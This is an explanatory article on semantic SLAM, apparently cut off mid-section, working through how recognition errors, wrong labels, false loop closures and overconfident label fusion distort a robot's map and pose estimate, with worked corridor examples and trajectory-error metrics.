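# Semantic SLAM and learned perception: how recognition errors reach a robot's map and position estimate

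## How a robot maps its surroundings, and where learned components enter

Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) is the problem of building a map of an unfamiliar place while working out one's position in it. Robot vacuum cleaners, drones, planetary rovers and virtual-reality headsets must all solve some version of it. The problem is circular because a robot needs its own position to put a doorway on the map, and needs the map to find its position. Hugh Durrant-Whyte and John Leonard coined the term in 1995, according to *SLAM Handbook* (Carlone, Kim and colleagues). The survey *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (Canh, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the concept to work by Smith and Cheeseman in the 1980s.

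Early maps mostly held geometry, such as points, lines and flat surfaces. Semantic SLAM also uses learned labels or feature vectors that describe objects, in the map or the estimation. These usually come from a neural network, which can mistake a chair for a table, a parked van for a moving one, or one stairwell for another. How the rest of the system uses the network's output determines whether such a mistake affects only the map or also distorts the robot's estimated path.

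### Drift and its correction

A wheeled robot in a long corridor can estimate each movement by counting the turns of its wheels, and this running estimate is called odometry. If each one-metre step carries an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 cm, then after 20 m out and 20 m back the errors add up to a standard deviation of 10 × √40, or about 63 cm. This accumulation of error is called drift, and further odometry only adds to it.

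Now suppose the robot is back at its starting point, but odometry puts it 60 cm further along. At the start, its camera detected a fire extinguisher 2 m ahead. It now detects an extinguisher 2 m ahead again, and each distance measurement has a standard deviation of 5 cm. If this is the same extinguisher, the robot must be back where it began, to within about 7 cm. Weighting each source by the inverse of its variance gives an estimate less than 1 cm from the true position. The estimates of its earlier positions change too. Because no measurement shows which steps caused the error, the best estimate spreads the correction evenly over all 40 steps, which shifts the robot's estimated position at the far end of the corridor by about 30 cm.

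A robot's *pose* is its position and orientation. The extinguisher in this example is a *landmark*, a mapped point or object that helps to fix the pose when the robot sees it repeatedly. A *loop closure* is a measurement that links the current pose to a place the robot visited earlier. According to the survey *Past, Present, and Future of Simultaneous Localization And Mapping* (Cadena, Carlone and colleagues, 2016), a robot without loop closures maps the world as an "infinite corridor" in which two points a metre apart may lie arbitrarily far from each other. Better odometry makes position error build up more slowly. The camera-and-inertial methods cited in the survey drift by less than 0.5% of the distance travelled, but that can still come to several metres after a kilometre.

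The correction depends on the judgement that both sightings show the same extinguisher. Deciding which mapped landmark a new detection shows is called *data association*. Corridors tend to have several identical extinguishers, which is an example of *perceptual aliasing*, where different places or objects look the same to the perception system. If the robot mistakes a second extinguisher for the first, the same calculation shifts its estimated path towards the wrong place just as strongly.

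SLAM systems divide this work between two parts. The *front end* turns raw sensor data into measurements and determines what matches what. The *back end* computes the poses and map that best fit those measurements. The front end is needed because nobody can write a usable formula for the brightness of every pixel as a function of the robot's pose, whereas the image position of one known point has a simple formula. Mandal (2026) still describes this division, with a fast odometry front end that supplies relative poses and a slower back end that optimises the relations among poses and map.

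### The estimation problem as a sum of squares

The back end's task is usually represented as a *factor graph*. Its nodes are the unknowns, which are the poses and landmarks. Its factors are the measurements, each of which connects a few unknowns and adds a penalty when they disagree with it. GTSAM's *Landmark-based SLAM*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, shows a small example in which odometry links the poses into a chain, several poses share a factor with each landmark, and a prior factor anchors the first pose. Without that prior, the whole map could slide or rotate freely, since every other measurement is relative.

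Cadena and colleagues derive the cost as follows. Let $\mathcal{X}$ stand for all the unknowns and $z_k$ for the $k$-th measurement, which involves only a small subset $\mathcal{X}_k$ of them. A known function $h_k$ predicts what the sensor should return for given values of those unknowns, so that $z_k = h_k(\mathcal{X}_k) + \epsilon_k$, where $\epsilon_k$ is random noise. If the noise terms are independent and Gaussian with mean zero, then the most probable $\mathcal{X}$ given all the measurements is the one that solves

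$$\mathcal{X}^{\star} = \arg\min_{\mathcal{X}} \sum_{k=0}^{m} \lVert h_k(\mathcal{X}_k) - z_k \rVert^2_{\Omega_k}, \qquad \lVert e \rVert^2_{\Omega} = e^{\top}\Omega\, e .$$

The residual $h_k(\mathcal{X}_k) - z_k$ is the predicted measurement minus the actual one. The matrix $\Omega_k$ is the inverse of the noise covariance, so it gives more weight to measurements from precise sensors. The term with $k=0$ is the prior.

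For the corridor, with poses $x_0,\dots,x_{40}$ along a line, odometry readings $u_i$ and the extinguisher at $\ell$, the sum is

$$\frac{x_0^2}{\sigma_0^2} + \sum_{i=1}^{40} \frac{(x_i - x_{i-1} - u_i)^2}{0.1^2} + \frac{(\ell - x_0 - 2)^2}{0.05^2} + \frac{(\ell - x_{40} - 2)^2}{0.05^2},$$

where a tiny $\sigma_0$ holds the first pose at zero. Minimising it gives the numbers above. The last term is the loop closure, and it has this form only because the front end attached the second sighting to $\ell$. Had the front end entered a new landmark $\ell'$ instead, the term would contain $\ell'$, which no other measurement constrains. The back end could then choose $\ell'$ to make the term exactly zero, and the drift would stay. Cadena and colleagues draw the same distinction between the two ways in which data association fails: a false match produces a wrong estimate, while a wrongly rejected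 match costs accuracy because fewer measurements remain.

For real robots $h_k$ is nonlinear, because rotations and camera projection are nonlinear. The solver therefore starts from an initial guess, often the odometry path, and approximates the cost around it by a quadratic. It minimizes the quadratic by solving a set of linear equations, then repeats the process from the new estimate. Each measurement involves only a few unknowns, so most coefficients in these equations are zero, and by 2016 standard libraries could solve problems with tens of thousands of variables in a few seconds.

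The assumptions that errors are independent and have zero mean are less likely to hold for learned components. A detector that misreads a half-hidden chair from one angle will probably misread it in the next thirty frames too, and those misreadings enter the sum as thirty separate pieces of evidence.

### Five places where a learned component can enter

**Object labels that match landmarks.** An object detector passes on very little. In Bowman, Atanasov and Daniilidis (2017), in *Probabilistic Data Association for Semantic SLAM*, one detection consists of a class such as "door", a confidence score and a bounding box. (Their detector was a deformable parts model, a method older than today's networks, but the interface is the same.) The probability of a detection, given the pose $x$ and a landmark with class $\ell^c$ and position $\ell^p$, splits into three factors:

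$$p(s \mid x, \ell) = p(s^c \mid \ell^c)\; p(s^s \mid \ell^c, s^c)\; p(s^b \mid x, \ell^p).$$

The first comes from the detector's confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each label to each true class. The second describes the scores for each combination of true and reported class. Only the third, for the box $s^b$, depends on the pose. It models the box as lying around the point where the landmark's centre would project into the image, with an uncertainty that grows with the size of the box.

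The label affects the pose only through the weight $w_{kj}$, the probability that detection $k$ shows landmark $j$. When the optimiser adjusts poses and positions, the class and score terms are constants and drop out, leaving the squared distance between the box and the landmark's projection, multiplied by $w_{kj}$. If the detector labels a chair as a table, weight moves from the correct landmark to a nearby table, and the optimiser shifts the camera estimate towards a position from which that table would appear where the box is.

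*SemanticLoop* (Yu and Shen, 2022) matches each detection to a single mapped object, whereas Bowman and colleagues keep a weighted average. The cost of matching detection $k$ to object $j$ is $1 - W\,p(l_k \mid l_j)$, where $W$ combines the overlap of the two outlines with the similarity of two learned feature vectors, and $p(l_k \mid l_j)$ again comes from the confusion matrix. In an invented example, $W = 0.8$ for the correct match and the network labels chairs and tables correctly 90% of the time. Matching a correctly labelled chair to its mapped object then has a cost of 0.28. If the network outputs "table", as it does for 5% of chairs, the same match has a cost of 0.96. A real table next to the chair with $W = 0.4$ would have a cost of 0.64, so the system would match the detection to the table instead. If there is no such table and 0.96 exceeds the system's threshold, the system adds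 a second object in the same place as the chair.

Yu and Shen's loop-closure step is less tolerant of labeling errors. It compares a graph of recently mapped objects with the graph of the whole map, and treats two objects as similar only if their labels match. The score for each pair of objects is the product of two such similarities, so one wrong label on the map removes the contribution of every pair that includes the mislabeled object. Yu and Shen reduce this risk by keeping only objects tracked over a certain number of frames, which removes flickering errors but not persistent ones.

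The sum of squares treats every landmark as stationary. To remove moving objects, a segmentation network can outline people and vehicles, and the front end then drops every image point inside the outlines. If the network misses a pedestrian, the moving points stay in the sum and are treated as fixed. The front end also loses good landmarks when the network masks a row of parked cars.

**Learned feature points.** Most visual front ends track small distinctive patches from image to image. Bowman and colleagues used ORB, a hand-designed method that finds such points and describes each with a short code. A learned replacement also outputs pixel coordinates and a descriptor vector for each point, and sometimes the matches as well. A single error is small and local, such as a window corner matched to the corner of the next window, or a point a few pixels off. Each image has hundreds of points,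 and a geometric check called RANSAC usually removes wrong matches by looking for one camera motion that explains most of the matches. This check can fail on a façade of identical windows, where many matches are shifted by the same amount and agree with one another. The back end often cannot reject these matches later. Bowman and colleagues, for example, treat object matches as uncertain but take the point matches from the external tracker as known.

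**Learned place descriptors.** To find loop closures, a system can condense each image into a vector and search the vectors stored earlier for close matches. The classical version counts "visual words", which are clusters of local patch descriptors. It performs well within a single session but fails under severe changes of light because the words no longer match. To address this, a network can be trained to give the same place similar vectors by day and by night. The network produces a short list of candidate places, which normally then go through a geometric check. A missed match leaves the drift uncorrected, while a false candidate that survives the check becomes a factor between two poses that may be hundreds of metres apart. Cadena and colleagues regard some false loop closures as unavoidable wherever places look alike. A network that ignores lighting and clutter may also ignore the details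 that distinguish two floors of an office building.

**Networks that estimate motion and depth jointly.** The last group takes over most of the front end. From two or more images, the network outputs the relative camera motion, a depth for each pixel and, in some designs, a confidence value. Its errors differ from those of the other four groups because they can occur without any mismatch. The depths can be smooth, plausible and 5% too large in every frame, so that a 20 m corridor comes out as 21 m. This breaks the zero-mean assumption, and averaging more frames does not help. Scale is especially prone to error because images from one moving camera fit a small near room and a large distant one equally well. Absolute scale therefore has to come from another sensor or from what the network has learned about the usual size of things. *PRISM-SLAM*, a 2026 system that runs on ordinary colour video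 at 30 frames per second, gets scale from learned depth. It also checks whether the depth stays consistent over time and gives less weight to regions where it does not, which replaces a mask's yes-or-no decision about moving things with a gradual one.

### From scanned chairs to foundation models

Researchers have been trying to attach meaning to robot maps for more than two decades, but for most of that time labels were added after the geometry had been estimated and did not affect it. *SLAM++* (Salas-Moreno, Newcombe and colleagues, 2013) included recognised objects in the estimation itself, in real time and without a neural network. The researchers first scanned each object they expected the system to encounter and stored its 3D model. As a depth camera recorded the room, the system used votes from pairs of surface points to propose a model and a pose, then accepted or rejected each candidate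 through a finer alignment. The finer alignment was needed because the initial pose could be off by up to 30° and 50 cm, even for correctly detected objects.

The accepted objects became nodes in a graph with the cost

$$\sum \big\lVert \log\!\big(Z_{i,o_j}^{-1}\, T_{wi}^{-1}\, T_{wo_j}\big) \big\rVert_{\Sigma_{i,o_j}} + \sum \big\lVert \log\!\big(Z_{i,i+1}^{-1}\, T_{wi}^{-1}\, T_{wi+1}\big) \big\rVert_{\Sigma_{i,i+1}} .$$

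$T_{wi}$ is the camera pose at time $i$ and $T_{wo_j}$ the pose of object $j$, both in world coordinates. $Z_{i,o_j}$ is the measured pose of the object relative to the camera, $Z_{i,i+1}$ is the measured motion between two frames, and the subscripts $\Sigma$ mark weighting by the uncertainty of each measurement. When measurement and estimate agree, the product inside the logarithm is the identity and the term is zero. This sum has the same form as the general one, but observing a known object gives its position and orientation relative to the camera, whereas observing a point gives only a direction. Tracking one object is therefore enough to locate the camera, but one misidentified object also introduces far more false information than one misplaced point. Salas-Moreno and colleagues recognized this risk and described how counts of good and bad alignments could be used to remove poorly performing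 objects.

Because it needed scanned models, the method worked only in rooms whose furniture somebody had already catalogued. In Yu and Shen's account, Fusion++ then built a model of each object during mapping, from outlines produced by a segmentation network, while QuadricSLAM and CubeSLAM reduced objects to ellipsoids and boxes, which a system can fit to ordinary 2D detections. Multi-robot systems followed. *SlideSLAM* (2024) classifies earlier work by whether it uses objects to help locate the robot between consecutive key poses or to recognise places and close loops. The distinction also matters for error, since a bad match between neighbouring poses bends the path locally, while a bad loop closure joins distant parts of the map.

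The newest systems are moving away from a fixed list of classes. Yoo, Kang and colleagues (2025) combine three foundation models, which are large networks, trained on broad data, that a SLAM system can reuse unchanged. MASt3R supplies 3D geometry from images, SAM outlines objects without naming them, and CLIP gives each object a feature vector that can be compared with any phrase. The system uses a single camera and no depth sensor. Canh and colleagues judge that implicit representations of this kind are more robust than explicit labels, though harder to explain and to optimise in a back end. Recognition errors still occur, and they are harder to weight correctly because Bowman's confusion matrix needs a finite list of classes and a count of past errors for each, which an open vocabulary lacks. A similarity of 0.31 between an object's vector and the word "door" is not a probability until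 somebody calibrates it.

### Measuring the damage

A low value of the error that the back end minimizes is weak evidence that the estimated camera path is accurate. Sturm, Engelhard and colleagues point out in *A Benchmark for the Evaluation of RGB-D SLAM Systems* that a system can bring this error to zero by using no sensor data at all. They instead compared estimated camera paths with the true ones, using 39 sequences they recorded with a Kinect depth camera while an external motion-capture system tracked it. The two measures they used for this comparison have become standard.

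The *absolute trajectory error* (ATE) first lays the estimated path over the true one as closely as possible and then takes the root mean square of the remaining distances. In the notation of Lee and Civera (2022), in *What's Wrong with the Absolute Trajectory Error?*, slightly simplified,

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \min_{s,R,t} \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert \tilde{t}_i - (s R\, t_i + t) \big\rVert^2},$$

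where $\tilde{t}_i$ is the true position of the camera at moment $i$, $t_i$ the estimated one, and $s$, $R$ and $t$ are the scale, rotation and shift of the alignment. For a system that estimates real metres, $s$ should stay at 1. If it does not, the alignment forgives exactly the error that a depth network is prone to: a path that is uniformly 5% too long scores zero.

Squaring also lets a few large errors dominate the ATE. If one of 100 positions is wrong by 10 m and the rest by 5 cm, the ATE is about 1 m, ignoring alignment. Reducing the other 99 errors to 1 cm lowers it by roughly a millimetre. Lee and Civera found in simulations that with just a few per cent of gross errors, the ATE barely changes with either the accuracy of the good part of the path or the number of failures. They propose a replacement that aligns by medians and caps each error. Recognition mistakes tend to be rare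 and large, so an average ATE over many runs may reflect little more than how often the system failed outright.

The *relative pose error* compares motions, not positions. If $Q_i$ is the true and $P_i$ the estimated pose at moment $i$, the error over an interval $\Delta$ is

$$E_i = \big(Q_i^{-1} Q_{i+\Delta}\big)^{-1}\big(P_i^{-1} P_{i+\Delta}\big),$$

that is, whatever is left after undoing the true motion from the estimated one. It suits the measurement of drift, and it needs no complete record of the true path, only some known relative poses. The two measures can disagree sharply. A single 2° heading error halfway along a 100 m corridor spoils one step and leaves the others perfect, so the relative error is small on average. The end of the path is nonetheless about 1.7 m off before alignment, and the ATE registers that.

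Neither measure evaluates the map. A robot's pose estimate may be accurate to the centimetre while its map records a glass door as an open passage or a stairwell as floor, and its path planner will use the map as it stands. Canh and colleagues note that few standard benchmarks exist for the quality of semantic maps, so a published evaluation can miss such errors. They also warn that wrong labels can introduce drift into the pose estimate once a system uses them for data association or loop closure. For example, if a robot maps a cabinet as a refrigerator on Monday, the mistake doesn't affect that day's trajectory. But if the detector labels the cabinet correctly when the robot returns on Friday, the labels differ, the match fails, and the drift that this landmark should have removed remains.

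## What the equations say about a single wrong label

Suppose a robot stands 10 m along a corridor. Odometry also puts it at 10 m, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the error that accumulates over 25 one-metre steps in the earlier corridor example. A detector measures an object 2 m ahead, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The map has a door at 12 m and a window at 13 m, and for now we assume both positions are exact. The object is the door, but the classifier, which labels doors and windows correctly 90% of the time, outputs "window".

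This invented case is small enough to solve by hand, and it contains every step by which a label can move a pose.

### How the label selects a landmark

Doherty, Baxter and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Data Association via Mixture Models for Robust Semantic SLAM*, score each candidate landmark $j$ by how probable the detection would be if it showed that landmark. As in the model of Bowman and colleagues, label and geometry multiply. For a single distance measurement the score is

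$$p(z \mid d=j) = \Big[\sum_c p(z^s \mid c)\, p(\ell_j^s = c)\Big] \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi S_j}}\, e^{-d_j^2/2}, \qquad d_j^2 = \frac{(z^p - h_j)^2}{S_j}.$$

The bracket is the label likelihood, which averages the confusion matrix's probability of the reported label $z^s$ for each class $c$ over the classes that landmark $j$ might have according to the map. The rest is the geometric likelihood, which compares the measured distance $z^p$ with the distance $h_j$ predicted from the map and the current pose. $S_j$ is the variance of that difference. Bowman and colleagues computed their weights as if the current pose were exact, whereas Doherty and colleagues include the pose uncertainty, and doing the same here gives $S = 0.5^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.26$ for both landmarks. The Mahalanobis distance $d_j$ is the difference between $z^p$ and $h_j$ in standard deviations.

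| | Door at 12 m | Window at 13 m |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted distance | 2 m | 3 m |
| Measured minus predicted | 0 m | −1 m |
| $d^2$ | 0 | 3.85 |
| Geometric likelihood, relative to the door | 1 | 0.146 |
| Probability of the label "window" | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.100 | 0.132 |
| Share | 43% | 57% |

A system that commits to the most probable match, which Doherty and colleagues call the most common approach, picks the window.

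The label favours the window by a factor of 9, which only narrowly outweighs the factor of 6.8 by which the geometry favours the door. If the standard deviation of the odometry were below about 0.47 m, the geometry would outweigh the label and the mistake would not harm the pose estimate. The same classifier can therefore be safe just after a loop closure, when odometry uncertainty is small, and dangerous 25 m later. Doherty and colleagues note more generally that long-term association is much harder than short-term association, because pose uncertainty can grow until many mapped landmarks are reasonable candidates.

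A more accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes, but the estimator gives each one more weight. If the confusion matrix gives 80% accuracy, the label multiplies the odds of a window over a door by only 4, and the door is still more probable. At 99% accuracy, it multiplies them by 99, and the window's probability is 94%.

Labels still help on average. In the example, the odometry is exactly right. If it errs at random by the stated amount, the robot matches 56% of mislabelled doors and 2% of correctly labelled ones to the window. These false matches make up 7% of all door detections, compared with 16% using geometry alone, and more than three quarters of them begin with a wrong label. With the 99% classifier, false matches fall to just under 1% of door detections, although about 91% of the doors it mislabels are falsely matched.

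### The gate

Before comparing candidates, most systems discard the implausible ones. If a match is correct and the noise model holds, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the measurement has numbers. The usual rule, described in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), is to choose a confidence level, look up the threshold that $d^2$ stays below with that probability for a correct match, and reject any candidate above it. If no mapped landmark passes, the system treats the detection as a new landmark.

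For one distance and 99% confidence, the threshold is 6.63, so the window, at 3.85, passes easily. Any landmark within 1.3 m of the true one would also pass, because the gate tests whether a match is plausible given the current uncertainty, which is large when the robot is drifting. A 95% gate, with a threshold of 3.84, would narrowly reject the window, but it would also reject one correct match in twenty. At ten detections a second, that is one correct match rejected every two seconds, and each could become a duplicate landmark.

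Some systems include the label in the gate. *BPDA-GMM* (Canh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a 99% threshold for three-dimensional positions but admits only landmarks whose most probable class matches the detected one. In the corridor, this would exclude the door before any comparison, and the only alternatives to a match based on the wrong label would be that the object is new or the detection is false. *LOSS-SLAM* (2024) drops class names and instead requires learned feature vectors to be sufficiently similar, along with the same kind of chi-squared test, which can still accept a neighbouring landmark.

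The Mahalanobis distance is also a poor substitute for the full likelihood when candidates differ in uncertainty, as *A Complete Derivation Of The Association Log-Likelihood Distance For Multi-Object Tracking* (2015) explains. Suppose the robot has mapped the window only roughly, with a standard deviation of 1 m. Then $S$ for the window rises to 1.26 and its $d^2$ drops to 0.79, because the same error counts for less when the predicted position is more uncertain. The factor $1/\sqrt{S_j}$ in the likelihood partly compensates for this. With that factor, the window is favored 73% to 27%; using only $e^{-d^2/2}$ and the label would give the window 86%.

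### The pull on the pose

Once the front end has chosen the window, the label drops out and leaves an ordinary distance measurement to the wrong landmark:

$$\frac{(x-10)^2}{0.5^2} + \frac{(13 - x - 2)^2}{0.1^2}.$$

The odometry term is smallest at $x=10$ and has a weight of $1/0.25 = 4$. The false term is smallest at $x=11$ and has a weight of $1/0.01 = 100$. The minimum of their sum is the weighted average, $(4\cdot 10 + 100 \cdot 11)/104 = 10.96$ m. The sensor measured the distance perfectly, but the false term still moved the position estimate almost a metre because the detector's distance is five times as precise as the odometry.

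Let $r$ be the gap between the position implied by the false match and the odometry position. The shift is then

$$\Delta x = \frac{0.25}{0.25+0.01}\; r \approx 0.96\, r ,$$

with no upper limit. Doubling the gap doubles the error. The cause is the square in the cost, whose slope grows in proportion to the residual, so the worst measurement pulls hardest. Lajoie, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models*, describe the same effect from the side of the cost: large residuals from spurious measurements dominate the sum. A measurement that is ten standard deviations off costs as much as a hundred measurements that are each off by one. Robust costs, which grow more slowly for large residuals, exist for this reason.

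Correct measurements reduce the error that a false match causes, but they don't set an upper limit on it. If the robot also has nine correctly matched landmarks of the same precision, a false match with a gap of 1 m moves its position estimate by only 10 cm. But a false loop closure to a place 100 m away would still move the estimate by 10 m, if it got past the gate. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2017) warn in *SLAM with Objects using a Nonparametric Pose Graph* that even one false association can make a factor-graph solver diverge.

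When the landmark's position is uncertain, part of the error goes into the map instead of the pose. For the roughly mapped window above, the pose moves by only 0.20 m, while the window's estimated position moves by 0.79 m, almost onto the door. Roughly mapped landmarks are therefore more likely to be falsely matched, but each false match shifts the pose less.

In the BPDA-GMM system, Canh and colleagues set to zero the derivative through which an object detection would affect the pose, so a detection can change the estimated positions of landmarks but not that of the robot. When they restored the derivative in an ablation test, the absolute trajectory error rose from 3.03 m to 14.18 m. The test does not isolate the effect of wrong labels, because the detected object centres were also far noisier than the odometry. A drawback of setting the derivative to zero is that ordinary sightings of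 known objects no longer correct drift, so only loop closures do.

### Why the reported uncertainty does not rise

The estimated position is now 0.96 m from the robot's true position. The reported standard deviation has fallen from 0.5 m to $1/\sqrt{104} \approx 0.098$ m, so the error is almost ten standard deviations. Under the estimator's model, an error this large has a probability of about $10^{-22}$.

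The fall follows from the formula. In the extended Kalman filter given by Gammelli and colleagues, a measurement changes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ by

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + K\,(z - h), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow (I - K H)\,\Sigma, \qquad K = \Sigma H^{\top} S^{-1},$$

where $H$ is the derivative of the predicted measurement with respect to the unknowns. The residual $z-h$ appears in the first update and is absent from the second. A measurement that agrees perfectly with the prediction and one that contradicts it by a metre shrink the covariance by exactly the same amount. Had the detector labelled the door correctly, the robot would have stayed at 10 m and reported the same 0.098 m. Factor graphs behave in the same way, because the matrix from which they derive uncertainty sums the derivatives and weights of the measurements and contains no residuals. The covariance therefore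 describes how precise the estimate would be if every match were right.

The residuals after optimisation are not much more informative. At the estimated position of 10.96 m, the window should be 2.04 m away, so the false measurement is off by only 4 cm, or 0.4 standard deviations. The odometry is off by 0.96 m, or 1.9 standard deviations, which happens by chance about once in eighteen times. An engineer checking the log for a faulty sensor would therefore suspect the wheel odometry, even though the error came from the false measurement.

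### How the error spreads and locks in

The robot now interprets every new observation from the wrong pose. If it has not moved and detects the door again at 2 m, this time with the correct label, the mismatch is again 0.96 m, because the door should be 1.04 m away from the estimated position of 10.96 m. But $S$ is now only $0.0096 + 0.01 = 0.0196$, which gives $d^2 = 47$, so the gate rejects the correct match. It accepts the window, with $d^2 = 0.08$, and the correctly labelled door becomes further evidence for the false position. This second mistake can happen without the wrong label and large drift that the first one required.

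New landmarks inherit the offset directly. For a sensor that measures a range $r$ and a bearing $\varphi$, Gammelli and colleagues place a landmark seen for the first time at

$$m_x = x + r\cos(\theta + \varphi), \qquad m_y = y + r\sin(\theta+\varphi),$$

with $(x, y, \theta)$ the estimated pose. A plant that really stands at 15 m therefore enters the map at 15.96 m, with a reported standard deviation of 0.14 m. If the robot now detects the real window, 3 m ahead, both mapped landmarks fail the gate and the system adds a second window at 13.96 m.

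Later measurements of these new landmarks then appear to confirm the pose used to place them. The robot next measures 5 m to the plant, the map predicts 5 m, and the residual is zero. Only a landmark mapped before the mistake can reveal the offset, and the gate may reject that one as it rejected the door. If the gate accepts it, a smoothing back end, which re-estimates the whole path, can jointly shift the affected poses and landmarks back. However, the false factor stays in the sum and keeps biasing the estimate unless it is removed. For the filter, Gammelli and colleagues note that spurious measurements can create false landmarks that persist indefinitely.

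### Three views, one mistake

A detector rarely sees an object only once. The common way to combine the labels from several views, known as the recursive Bayesian update, multiplies the probabilities:

$$p(c \mid \text{all views}) \;\propto\; p(c) \prod_{t} p_t(c),$$

where $p_t(c)$ is the probability that view $t$ gives to class $c$. The product is correct if errors in different views are independent. Three "window" labels from a 90% classifier then give odds of $9 \times 9 \times 9 = 729$ to 1 for a window. But if the door has a large glass pane and the robot is standing still, all three labels have the same cause, and the real evidence is still close to 9 to 1.

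Correia Marques, Zhai and colleagues (2023) call this double-counting in *On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping*. In their example, a network gives a class a probability of 0.51 in each of 50 similar views, and combining them gives that class a probability of 0.88 in the map.

They also tested whether calibrating the network would fix the problem. They adjusted two segmentation networks by temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Then they built maps of 100 indoor scenes and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For the Segformer network, calibration on single images reduced the gap per pixel from 0.124 to 0.114, but the gap in the fused map only went from 0.451 to 0.450. When they chose the constant to suit the map instead, the map's gap fell to 0.176 and the pixel gap rose to 0.546. The second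 network, ESANet, showed the same pattern, so calibrating confidence on single images does not guarantee a calibrated map. Double-counting predicts this result, because the product of fifty nearly identical predictions is sensible only if each one is made to look much less certain than it is.

Better fusion has shown less benefit for a robot's later tasks. In a simulated search for named objects, an agent succeeded in 60.4% of episodes when it averaged the probabilities instead of multiplying them, compared with 59.6% when it used its original map. The standard error was about 2.2 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

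An overconfident map label can affect the pose estimate through the bracketed term in the first equation. Suppose the window at 13 m is instead a second door, correctly mapped, and the map records the first door as a window at odds of 729 to 1. The robot looks at the first door and the classifier correctly outputs "door". The likelihood of that label is 0.90 for the second door but about 0.10 for the first. Multiplying by the same geometric terms as before gives 0.132 for the second door and 0.101 for the first, so the wrong landmark is again more probable, by 57% to 43%. This time the error comes from frames the system processed long ago rather than from the current label.

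### Errors that agree with one another

Errors can be dependent because they repeat over time, but also because of the building itself. Many checks for false matches assume that correct matches agree and false ones scatter. If errors were spread evenly over a 20 m corridor, a second false match would imply the same position as the first, to within 10 cm, about once in a hundred times. Four false matches would agree by accident about once in a million times, so agreement would be excellent evidence that the matches were correct.

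Perceptual aliasing removes the scatter. Suppose a robot sees five doors in a corridor where identical doors are 3 m apart. If its position estimate shifts by 3 m, each door falls exactly on the next one in the map, and all five matches agree perfectly. Only the odometry provides evidence against the shift. That evidence is strong when the odometry has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, since the shift is then six standard deviations. After a long drive, when the standard deviation has reached 3 m, the true position is only 1.6 times as probable as the one next to it. Detecting more doors does not change this ratio, because every door fits both positions equally well, but it does shrink the reported uncertainty. Five doors, each measured with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, bring it down to 4.5 cm, whichever position the system has chosen.

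Lajoie and colleagues note that SLAM failures are made worse because a robot collects data in sequence, so one confusing stretch yields many false matches that are consistent with one another. Many robust methods keep the largest consistent set of measurements and discard the rest, assuming that most matches are correct. Mu and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail for object maps, because a detector that outputs "chair" does not indicate which chair. If a system starts by treating all chairs as one landmark, most of the measurements contradict one another, and keeping the largest consistent set would delete every chair but one.

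Doherty and colleagues measured this effect on stereo video from the KITTI driving dataset, with detected cars as the only landmarks. Every landmark had the same label, so the system had to use geometry to distinguish between cars in a row. Committing to the single most probable match produced false loop closures and a root-mean-square position error of 62 m, with a maximum of 126 m. On the same data, a mixture factor, which keeps several candidate matches and the option of rejecting them all, reduced the error to 7.7 m. This suggests that the matching rule contributed more to the error than the detector did, though the result comes from a single sequence.

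Learned place recognition also produces long runs of agreeing errors. *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (2026) examines an indoor sequence in which someone had moved the window blinds between mapping and testing. For a stretch of consecutive frames, none of the nine mapped images that the network retrieved came from the right place, although the map contained a nearby one. The researchers deliberately searched for such a case, so it shows that these runs occur but not how often. The network's own score may not reveal the errors. *3D Foundation Model-Based Loop Closing for Decentralized Collaborative SLAM* (2026) reports that image similarity from the place-recognition network CosPlace was not enough to separate good matches from bad ones.

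### Beyond the linear case

In the corridor, fixing the match to either the door or the window gives an objective with one minimum, which any solver finds. If the back end keeps both candidates and uses whichever fits better, the objective has two minima, one at 10.00 m and a slightly lower one at 10.96 m. Measured as a sum of squared errors, with each error in standard deviations, the objective is 4.6 at the first minimum and 4.1 at the second, and it rises to 28 between them. A solver that starts on one side of this peak and only moves downhill cannot reach the minimum on the other side. Later measurements can lower the peak or change the relative heights of the minima, but until they do, the starting point determines the answer.

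Rotation creates further local minima even when every match is fixed. In the cost that Lajoie and colleagues use, a heading error of $\alpha$ in the plane adds an amount proportional to $1-\cos\alpha$, so its pull on the heading is proportional to $\sin\alpha$. For small angles this cost is nearly quadratic, as in the corridor example, but the pull is strongest at 90° and falls to zero at 180°. If a false loop closure has turned part of the path by nearly 180°, the correct measurements there do little to turn it back. Linearisation also affects the covariance, because the derivatives are evaluated at the estimated pose. A wrong pose therefore gives slightly wrong uncertainties, and Gammelli and colleagues warn that repeated linearisation tends to make them too small.

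Real solvers therefore depend on a good initial guess, which is hard to get when the data contain outliers. *Advances in Inference and Representation for Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2021) notes that loss functions that limit the influence of outliers tend to add poor local minima, which makes the starting point matter more, and that the usual methods for computing a starting point are unreliable on contaminated data. A front end that caught every false match would avoid both problems, but McGann, Rogers and Kaess (2022) explain in *Robust Incremental Smoothing and Mapping (riSAM)* that data association under perceptual aliasing is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the map grows. Methods fast enough to run on a robot have to approximate, so some false matches will reach the back end.

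## Experiments that corrupt labels on purpose

The corridor example follows one wrong label through one system, with invented numbers. To measure the effect of wrong labels over a whole path, researchers take a run for which they know every correct match, replace a chosen share of the labels with wrong ones, and measure how far the estimated path moves. Most of these experiments vary the matching rule as well as the mislabelling rate, because a wrong label affects the estimated path through the match the system bases on it.

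### Four matching rules

Let $e_{kj}$ be the gap, in standard deviations, between detection $k$ and the place where landmark $j$ should appear. This gap changes as the solver adjusts the poses and landmark positions.

The simplest rule commits to one match per detection. In the notation of Bowman and colleagues, the system picks the most probable set of matches $D$ under its current estimates $\mathcal{X}^0$ and $\mathcal{L}^0$ of poses and landmarks, then solves for new estimates as if those matches were certain:

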